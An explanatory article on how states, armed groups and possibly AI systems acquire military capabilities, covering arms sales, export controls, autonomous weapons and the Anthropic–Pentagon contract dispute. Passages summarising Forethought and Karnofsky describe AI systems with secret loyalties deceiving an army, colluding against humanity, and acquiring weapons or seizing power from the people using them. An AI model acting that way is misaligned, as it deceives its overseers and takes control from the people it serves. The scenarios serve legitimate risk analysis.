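# Buying or secretly building military capabilities: states, armed groups, AI systems and arms control

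## What is the difference between buying a military capability and making one in secret?

A military capability is the ability to produce a military effect, such as destroying a bridge, shutting down a power station or keeping hostile drones away from an airfield. States, armed groups and others gain capabilities mainly by buying them or making them. A lawful buyer needs the consent of the seller and usually of the seller's government, and either can refuse. The sale also leaves records, such as contracts, licences, shipping papers and bank transfers. Someone who builds a weapon in secret hopes to avoid both the risk of refusal and the records.

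Many of the controls governments use to limit the spread of weapons rely on those refusals and records. A newer and less settled question is how well these controls would work if artificial intelligence (AI) did much of the designing, ordering and manufacturing. The question is most pressing for drones, autonomous weapons and cyber tools, which depend heavily on software and often on parts that anyone can buy.

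### Why a weapon is not yet a capability

A weapon is only one part of a military capability. NATO (2025) defines a capability as the ability to create an effect by combining eight things: doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership development, personnel, facilities and interoperability (the ability to work with allied forces). Weapons come under materiel. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Lines of Development analysis with MODAF* (2009), since withdrawn, lists a slightly different eight, including information, infrastructure and logistics. Australia's defence planners use a similar list, but according to The Strategist's *Defining the capability issue*, people outside defence planning tend to treat a platform (a ship, an aircraft, a vehicle) as if it were the capability.

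Even the United States, which has the richest armed forces in the world, had equipment for stopping drones before it was ready to use it. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memorandum on the problem. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he wanted to clear obstacles in four areas: permission to operate the equipment and connect it to military networks, access to radio frequencies, safety reviews and legal reviews. Under the memorandum, buying or delivering a system counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right people, policies, permissions and training in place.

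An armed group does not have to wait for a government office to approve its use of radio frequencies, but to use a drone it still needs a pilot, a supply of batteries and explosives, a way of finding targets, and people who will carry on after the first losses. It can buy some of this with the weapon, since sellers often offer training and spare parts. Organisation and doctrine are harder to buy, and a group that lacks them may own a lot of equipment but achieve little with it.

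NATO defines a capability by its effect. The alliance may ask a member to provide a clear picture of what is happening on the ground in some area, and the member chooses the equipment, such as satellites, manned aircraft or a large number of cheap drones. An acquirer (whoever gains the capability) has the same freedom, so a government that blocks the sale of one item may only push the acquirer towards another. Because people are part of the capability, software that flies, aims or navigates does part of the crew's work and supplies some of what the official lists enter under personnel and training.

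### People who use AI, and AI that acquires for itself

States acquire by far the most military capabilities. Within NATO, member states buy, own and operate the vast majority of military systems, while private industry makes, repairs and eventually retires most of the platforms. A company therefore usually makes these systems for someone else, though nothing physically prevents it from keeping them.

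Armed groups and individuals lag far behind, but cheap parts have put more capabilities within their reach. In a speech covered in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, Hegseth credited cheap computing, "superintelligence" and commercial manufacturing with the spread of low-cost precision strike. He had an interest in making that claim because he was announcing a new command for autonomous warfare, but the war in Ukraine gives it some support. An estimate in the article attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to drones, which Ukraine turned to because it was short of armour and aircraft. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons, according to the Turkish news channel Anews.

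AI systems may in time acquire military capabilities, by gaining control of weapons for purposes of their own. This is easy to confuse with people using AI to help them acquire weapons, or putting AI inside the weapons.

The American military's use of AI in targeting is a case of people acquiring a capability, rather than an AI system acquiring one. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a doctrine approved in April 2026 that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Whichever description fits the systems of the next few years, the United States is the acquirer because it chose to have the weapons and controls them.

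The same is true of most of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a head of state, an officer or the head of an AI company might seize power with AI systems much more capable than those of early 2025. Some of its scenarios involve "secret loyalties", in which an AI system appears to serve an army but secretly obeys one person. Although the system deceives the army, it is still a tool, and the person it obeys is the acquirer.

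Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, considers AI systems that acquire military capabilities for themselves. Karnofsky writes that people who hear of dangerous AI tend to think of humans misusing it. He asks readers to suppose instead that many AI systems, for whatever reason, work together against humanity, and then considers how they could get the means. They might buy what they need, either through human allies who rent property and servers or by signing contracts digitally and paying from a bank account or in cryptocurrency. They might make their own military equipment by setting up robots to build it. Or they might break into computer systems widely enough to disable or control other people's equipment. The details are speculative, as Karnofsky says, and he assumes the hostile intent in order to examine the means.

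One way to tell who is acquiring a capability is to ask whose purpose the acquisition serves and who controls the result. Suppose an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, accounts or machines) works in the purchasing department of an arms manufacturer. If it orders engines because the firm wants them, it is a tool, even if no employee ever reads the order. If it ordered them for its own purposes and could keep the firm from using them, it would be the acquirer. The first situation can also turn into the second. Forethought describes a possible case in which plotters stage a coup with AI systems whose real aims they have misjudged, succeed for a while, and then lose power to the systems.

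### The routes

Acquirers can buy or make a military capability openly, or do so illicitly or in secret, and they often combine buying with making. They can also seize one, which requires neither a willing seller nor a factory.

| Route | What the acquirer does | Who might refuse or report it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed purchase | Buys weapons or parts with every permission the law requires | Sellers, licensing officials, banks, shippers |
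| Illicit purchase | Buys without permission or by deceit, for example through a front company (a firm that hides the real buyer behind an ordinary business) | Sellers who are not in on it, banks, customs officers, informers |
| Declared production | Makes the weapon with the knowledge of the authorities entitled to know | Regulators, legislators, inspectors, employees |
| Covert manufacture | Makes the weapon or its main parts while hiding the work from those authorities | Employees, suppliers, neighbours, intelligence services |
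| Open purchase, secret assembly | Buys ordinary parts openly and turns them into weapons out of sight | Parts suppliers, if an order looks odd; after that, the same people as for covert manufacture |
| Seizure | Steals, captures or hacks what someone else already has | The owner, on noticing |

The mixture of open purchase and secret assembly is common because few acquirers can make everything themselves. A small drone needs motors, a battery, a camera and a flight computer, which commercial factories mass-produce for film crews and farmers. These parts are *dual-use items*, meaning goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. A supplier who ships motors to a drone workshop sees an ordinary order. If the motors then go to an unauthorised user or use, this is *diversion*, even though the sale may have been lawful.

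A group that seizes a tank still needs a trained crew and spare parts. Software is easier to take, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice for a long time. Hacking becomes more rewarding as weapons need fewer people, since a hijacked vehicle that drives and aims itself needs no crew. Forethought judged in 2025 that military systems were already vulnerable to cyberattack, but were not autonomous or numerous enough for a hacker to gain an army by hijacking them.

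Whether a military capability was bought or made does not determine whether it was acquired legally. Smugglers buy weapons unlawfully, for example, while licensed factories are allowed to make them. Even seizure can be lawful, since the laws of war let an army keep enemy equipment it captures on the battlefield. A purchase can also follow every procedure and still serve an unlawful end. In one of Forethought's examples, a head of state misuses the procurement system to equip a personal guard for a later coup.

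Covert manufacture means hiding the work from authorities entitled to know of it, so not every secret programme is covert manufacture. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before admitting in 1988 that it existed. The Air Force kept the aircraft secret from the public and, it hoped, from the Soviet Union, but the officials who had to approve and pay for it knew. The programme was therefore classified, not covert. Who is entitled to know depends on the law that applies. If two states ran identical hidden factories but only one had promised to declare its factory to international inspectors, only that state would be deceiving them.

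Two kinds of rules apply to buying and making military capabilities. *Arms control* means agreed limits, usually between states, on having, making, transferring or using weapons. *Export control* is national law that requires permission before listed goods, software or knowledge cross a border or pass to a foreigner, so it does little to stop a workshop that buys its parts at home.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

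An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), similarly defines it as a weapon that needs no "further intervention by an operator" to choose and attack targets after someone has switched it on. Weapons whose operator can step in but does not have to also count.

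Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* concludes that it "arguably" meets the Pentagon's technical definition of an autonomous weapon. The American MQ-9 Reaper drone does not meet the definition in ordinary use, because a crew on the ground flies it, chooses the target and decides when to fire. Many guided missiles don't meet it either. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, because a human picks the target and the missile only finds its way there. The Pentagon directive also excludes cyber tools, however independently they act.

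Hardware alone does not always determine whether a weapon is autonomous. Just Security describes the American firm Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves and could plausibly count as autonomous weapons. The firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in practice. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked fully autonomously in Libya, but its manufacturer disputes this. If the difference can lie in a setting or a standing order, a state may buy a weapon under one description and use it under another, and an inspector who takes the weapon apart may not be able to tell.

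Governments have not agreed on a definition. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review its directive within 90 days. That November, states meeting in Geneva extended their experts' talks by two years without deciding whether any new rules would be binding.

### The people an acquirer needs

Most of the routes in the table involve people who could obstruct them. A sales manager can turn down a strange order, a licensing officer can ask who the goods are really for, and a machinist can tell the police what the workshop is making. Forethought observes that building a significant military force has so far taken many people a long time, which makes it almost impossible to hide, and that people's reluctance to follow unlawful orders has restrained rulers and commanders.

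Governments appoint licensing officers to block some weapons purchases. Machinists, purchasing clerks, pilots and engineers can also act as a check, for example by asking what a part is for, but only because the work needs them. That check disappears when a machine does their job. AI systems can already do some of the desk work, and Forethought argues that later systems, with robots, could do enough of the rest for a small group to build a force in secret. Controls on weapons depend on sellers, workers and officials who can refuse or report, so they may weaken if AI reduces the number of people an acquirer needs.

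## How does a state lawfully buy weapons and military AI, and who can stop the sale?

India's purchase of 31 American MQ-9B drones illustrates how many people must agree to a large arms sale. In June 2023 India's defence ministry formally accepted that the armed forces needed the aircraft, and India then asked the US government for them. Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, held up the formal notice to Congress for months while he pressed the Biden administration about an alleged Indian plot to kill a Sikh activist on American soil. On 1 February 2024 the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency notified Congress of a possible sale worth an estimated $3.99 billion, including missiles, guided bombs and support. India's cabinet committee on security approved the purchase in October 2024, and the two governments signed the same month. The first aircraft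 are due in about 2029.

### The two American routes

India bought the drones through a Foreign Military Sale. The buyer sends a letter of request to the US government, which replies with a letter of offer setting out the equipment, the price and the conditions. Once the buyer signs, the Pentagon orders the weapons from the manufacturer through its own procurement system and delivers them to the buyer. The alternative is a direct commercial sale, in which the buyer negotiates with the company and the company applies to the State Department for an export licence. Many buyers use both. India also signed a contract for the drones' manufacturer, General Atomics, to maintain them in India.

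| | Foreign Military Sale | Direct commercial sale |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | US government | The manufacturer |
| Permission | The State Department approves the sale and the Pentagon issues the letter of offer | The State Department issues an export licence |
| Buyer's promises about use | In the letter of offer | In the licence papers, with an end-user certificate for major equipment |
| Checks on use | The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme | The State Department's Blue Lantern programme |

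An *end-user certificate* is the buyer's signed statement of who will use the goods and for what. In the American version, the buyer also promises not to resell or re-export them without the US government's consent, and the State Department can require the buyer's government to sign as well. If the weapons turn up elsewhere, officials can hold the signer responsible. But the certificate is only a promise, and an official who doubts it has to make enquiries before issuing the licence.

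The government must also notify Congress of large sales on either route. In April 2025, when President Trump told officials to propose higher thresholds, this applied to sales of major defence equipment worth $14 million or more, and of any defence articles and services worth $50 million or more. For NATO members and a few other close allies, the thresholds were $25 million and $100 million. Once notified, Congress normally has 30 days, or 15 for those allies, to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale.

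Congress has never stopped a sale with such a resolution. The president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 1986 the Senate fell one vote short of overriding Ronald Reagan's veto of a resolution to block a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. A president can also declare an emergency and skip the waiting period, as the first Trump administration did in 2019 for 22 sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Congress has more leverage earlier, when the State Department informally consults the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees. Cardin used that stage to delay the Indian sale. But only custom requires this consultation, and in February 2025 the State Department went ahead with weapons for Israel over the objection of the senior Democrat on the House committee.

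Britain gives its legislature a smaller role than the United States does, and its courts a larger one. Ministers decide each licence against published criteria, one of which forbids exports where there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the goods in serious violations of the laws of war. Parliament learns of licences afterwards, from reports. Campaigners can ask a court whether ministers applied the criteria properly, though British judges have been reluctant to replace ministers' judgement with their own. American judges have generally declined to review individual arms sales at all. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia, because they had not assessed whether earlier Saudi air strikes in Yemen broke the laws of war. Ministers stopped granting new licences for about a year, made the assessment, called the violations isolated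 incidents and resumed. In 2025 the High Court refused to stop exports of British parts for the F-35 fighter that could reach Israel, holding that the decision belonged to ministers.

### What happens after delivery

Under the Blue Lantern programme, American embassy staff check some buyers and middlemen before shipment to verify that they are genuine, and check some deliveries afterwards to verify that the goods are where they should be. Fewer than one-third of the cases the State Department closed in fiscal year 2025 had unfavourable results, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the official report. Officials pick cases that look risky, so this share does not represent American arms exports as a whole. An unfavourable result can also mean that a buyer's papers did not match or that a firm would not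 cooperate, rather than that goods went astray.

The follow-up on government-to-government sales looks weaker. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found that in February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 incidents in which foreign partners might have broken their promises about use, transfer or security. The State Department has to investigate these incidents and report substantial violations to Congress. GAO found that the department had reported three since 2019 and could not show that it had decided whether most of the known incidents met the legal test for reporting. The department had also not shared its findings with the American officials abroad who could have prevented a repeat. A legislator deciding whether to object to a new sale may therefore not know whether the buyer kept its promises on earlier ones.

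### Legal review before use

Even if the seller approves the sale, the buyer has its own legal duty to review the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, binds more than 170 states. When one of them studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Its lawyers ask, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target and whether it causes needless suffering. They report to their own government, and no international body checks their work. Few states have published their review procedures. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon lawyers conduct similar reviews under the department's own rules.

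Autonomous weapons make the lawyers' job harder because their legality depends on how software behaves in places where nobody has tried it. The Pentagon deals with this in Directive 3000.09, whose definition of an autonomous weapon is in the previous section. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the weapon must pass realistic tests. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve them before the forces field them.

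Weapons that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for other weapons if there is an urgent military need. If machine learning changes how a system operates, the Pentagon has to test it again. These rules are departmental policy rather than statute, so the review that the White House ordered in 2026 could change them without a vote in Congress.

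### Buying an AI model

A manufacturer loses control of an artillery shell when the buyer takes delivery. A supplier's control over an AI model depends largely on whose machines the model runs on. A supplier that runs the model itself can change it, look for forbidden uses or cut the customer off. If the buyer runs a copy on its own systems, the supplier can do little until the buyer wants a newer version.

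The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two versions of Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic. The commercial version has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. In 2025 it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The Pentagon uses a separate version, Claude Gov, through cloud companies and contractors. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks that model, and cannot alter it or switch it off. To update Claude Gov, Anthropic trains a new model to replace it, rather than sending small updates as an ordinary software firm would. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test the replacement before use.

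The contract was therefore Anthropic's only means of limiting how the military used a model already in service. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The company could not enforce either prohibition technically.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The two sides had worked together under these terms for some time. Anthropic passed an 18-month security vetting and in July 2025 won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

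Two days after a meeting with Hegseth, Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that today's most capable models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but said such weapons may one day be critical to national defence. His objection to surveillance was that AI can assemble scattered, lawfully purchased records into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

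For the Pentagon, the dispute was about who decides how the department uses the model. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. In a four-page memorandum on 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted to constrain the department beyond what the law requires, had become hostile in the press, and might disable or alter the model during operations. In a later declaration, he described a meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception, an arrangement that an officer could hardly rely on during an operation.

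By then the government had already acted. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated it a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

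On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. One of the laws concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system, and the judge saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge also cited an email from 4 March, after the designation, in which Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement. She wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

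A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that the company's good intentions made no difference under this law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in service. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

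The Washington judges were responding to a real problem, since a buyer cannot tell what a model will refuse to do by inspecting its weights. But most leading AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to many other suppliers if they got into a dispute with the Pentagon.

In October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had overlooked evidence of retaliation (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep removing Claude, and contractors may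 not use it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may still use it.

An AI company can refuse a military use in its contract, but it may lose the customer and much other business. The Pentagon can still get the capability from another company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Some writers recommend that governments buy from several suppliers as protection against coups, but this also lets a government work around any one supplier that objects. If the contract permits any lawful use, the main American limits on autonomous weapons are the laws of war and the Pentagon's own directive.

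### What China's military asks for

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its requests to suppliers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 for AI in command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They found that the PLA was pursuing a broad range of projects and favored prototypes and short deadlines. It was also seeking advanced American-designed chips and using language models trained on American hardware. CSET concludes from this that looser export controls would help the PLA.

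A companion study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, covers the suppliers, using 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from the same two years. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties were still the leading suppliers. But of the 1,560 organisations that won these contracts, only 338 won more than one.

Openly published tenders give outsiders an unusually good view of a military build-up. The requests and awards show what an army wants and whom it hired, but they don't prove that the system worked or that any unit received it. The most sensitive purchases probably never appear in public notices.

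### Faster sales and fewer checks

The American government wants to sell and buy weapons more quickly. In *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy*, an executive order of 6 February, Trump (2026) starts by claiming that American military equipment is the best in the world and the reason the United States dominates defence exports. The order changes the government's priorities but not the legal steps of a sale, because it does not amend the Arms Export Control Act, the main statute on arms exports. According to JD Supra's *New Executive Order, ‘Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy’*, a briefing for exporters, officials will increasingly favour allies and sales that strengthen American industry, and they intend to streamline both sales routes while keeping compliance checks.

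The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) presents the strategy as one of a series of orders meant to stop red tape from slowing the arms industry's response to new threats. The complaint is reasonable. India will receive its first MQ-9B more than five years after formally stating its need, and a buyer who finds Washington too slow can go to a supplier that asks fewer questions. CSET researchers make a similar case about American military purchasing, arguing that the PLA's short deadlines should push the United States to reform its own process.

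Critics object to what the government may give up for faster sales. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* argues that officials following the order will put commercial aims above strategic ones. A second Stimson analysis warns that this could undermine the principle that American security partnerships should bring long-term strategic benefits. An official told to close sales has less reason to delay one over doubts about the end user, and GAO's findings suggest that later checks may not make up for the weaker scrutiny.

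The dispute over weapons the Pentagon buys for itself is about testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees realistic trials of new weapons to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere. Removing duplicate paperwork would reduce some of the delay in buying weapons with little harm. Cutting trials is riskier, particularly for AI, because a supplier may replace its model several times a year and each version can behave differently from the one the military tested.

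## What do export controls reach, and where do they stop?

The State Department licenses direct commercial sales of weapons, but most export licensing concerns less obvious items, such as machine tools, chemicals, computer chips and technical drawings. In June 2026 the United States also used export law to cut foreigners off from two AI models, and lawyers began to argue about what counts as an export.

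### How a control list works

The United States has two main export control lists. The State Department keeps the Munitions List, which covers weapons and other equipment designed for military use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a longer list of dual-use items. An exporter first looks for the entry that matches its product, such as 3A090 for Nvidia's H100, a chip for training and running AI models. The exporter then checks why the government controls the item, whether that reason applies to the destination, whether an exception applies, and whether the buyer is on a blacklist. If no entry describes the product, the exporter can usually ship it without a licence.

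Many control-list entries set numerical limits so that exporters can classify a product from its specification sheet. Manufacturers can also use the limits to design products that fall just under them. In October 2022, BIS restricted AI chips partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links. A year later, BIS dropped that measure and added a limit on computing power per unit of chip area. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the new limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the restricted ones.

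### Unlisted goods, emails and foreign colleagues

No list can include every part that a weapon maker might use, so a *catch-all control* requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden end use or user, such as a missile programme or a foreign military intelligence service. Under American rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from an exporter's deliberate failure to ask. BIS can also notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter binds only that company, so competitors may keep selling the same item.

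Export controls can apply to information as well as goods. Emailing a blueprint abroad, or explaining over the phone to someone abroad how to make a controlled part, is an *intangible transfer* and may need a licence, just as exporting the part does. Customs officers have no package to inspect, so enforcement depends largely on company records and on employees who report suspected violations.

Sharing technology inside the United States can legally count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that when someone in the country releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the Commerce Department treats this as a *deemed export* to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under the rule. The State Department has a similar rule for military technology.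 In 2009 a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, to four years in prison, partly for letting a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with restricted data from an Air Force drone project.

Two exclusions matter for AI. The Commerce rules do not cover most published information and software, which anyone can already obtain. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

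### Three agreements among suppliers

A national control list achieves little if the buyer can get the same item from another country. Governments therefore coordinate their lists through several informal groups, three of which matter most here.

| Agreement | Began | What its lists cover | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional weapons and a wide range of dual-use items | 42 states, including Russia and India but not China |
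| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, rockets, drones, and equipment for making them | 35 states, including Russia and India but not China |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Materials and equipment that could help make chemical or biological weapons | 42 states and the European Union, including India but not Russia or China |

The Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement all take decisions by consensus, and none is a treaty. They have no inspectors and cannot punish a member. Their lists gain legal force only when governments write them into their own law, as the European Union does in a regulation that binds its 27 members. Even then, each government decides its own licence applications. To avoid undercutting each other, members of the first two regimes agree to consult any member that has refused an export before approving essentially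 the same one. The Wassenaar Arrangement does not require this.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose lists also cover some software for breaking into computers, makes decisions by consensus. This has become a serious problem because Russia is a member and can block any change. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, Britain, Japan and several European states have increasingly added new technologies to their national lists without waiting for the group. This is faster, but exporters may face different rules in each country.

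The Missile Technology Control Regime sorts missiles and drones by range and payload. Category I covers complete systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The founders chose 500 kilograms because it was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting Category I systems. Systems that can fly 300 kilometres with a lighter load fall under Category II, and governments have much more discretion over exporting them.

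By these figures, the MQ-9B drones that India is buying belong in Category I. But in 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, which removed the presumption of refusal for the MQ-9B. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and decided to review exports of large drones like those of crewed military aircraft instead of missiles. The United States needed no other member's consent for either change, because each government interprets the guidelines for itself.

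Supporters of the change point out that a reusable drone resembles an aircraft more than a missile, and that China sold armed drones to Middle Eastern buyers whom Washington had turned away. Opponents worry that another member could follow the precedent and reinterpret the guidelines to allow exports of something more dangerous, and that the United States would then find it harder to object.

### Which items need a licence?

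An exporter needs a licence to send an armed drone to almost any foreign country. Armed drones are on the Munitions List because of what they are, so the requirement applies even if the buyer is friendly or the purpose peaceful. Those facts affect only whether the State Department grants the licence.

A hobby drone usually doesn't need an export licence. The Wassenaar list covers civilian drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight and stay up for an hour, or for half an hour if they can also cope with strong gusts. Many camera drones don't meet these criteria. A licence may still be necessary if the destination is under sanctions or the exporter knows of a forbidden use. Since September 2024, China, which makes most of the world's small drones, has also prohibited the export for military purposes of civilian drones that are not on its control list. Both armies in Ukraine have nonetheless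 flown Chinese camera drones in large numbers. A shop that sells to a middleman may not know where the drone is going, and it has little commercial reason to find out.

Whether an AI chip needs an American export licence depends on its power, its destination and where the buyer's parent company is based. BIS measures a chip's power by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main controls on data-centre chips start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips with especially high performance for their area. A German university can buy H100s without a licence, but the German subsidiary of a Chinese company needs one.

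Published model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, need no export licence, and anyone with a copy can run the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a control entry, 4E091, for the weights of some advanced models. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule exempted models whose developers had released the weights publicly. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and has since abolished it. A developer can therefore let anyone download a model, including people to whom it could not legally sell the chips that trained it.

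### American chip controls since November 2026

Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to companies based in China and other restricted countries wherever those companies operated, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Since 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had refused licences for China by default. In January 2026, it began to review applications for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case.

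These rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. A company in Shanghai could, for example, use American chips in a Malaysian data centre without taking delivery of them. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to treat some such arrangements as a warning sign of a forbidden military use, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. Eighteen months later it turned the warning into a specific licence requirement.

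The new rule took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country such as China. TechCrunch put the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers cannot avoid the rule by splitting the chips between sites that work as one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

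The exporter has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. This is a stricter version of the catch-all principle, because the exporter can no longer plead ignorance when the data centre does not answer. The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion. American-owned companies there can file monthly reports instead.

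How well this works will depend on enforcement, including tracking chips after they are sold. As of July 2026, BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025. That was the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures reported by S&P Global (2026). At the time, BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

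### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, particularly against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defending software. A week earlier Trump had signed an executive order to set up a voluntary system in which developers show the government their most capable models before release. The order stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing (National Law Review, *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, 2026). But it did not mention export controls, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) thought the most capable cyber models were strong candidates for them.

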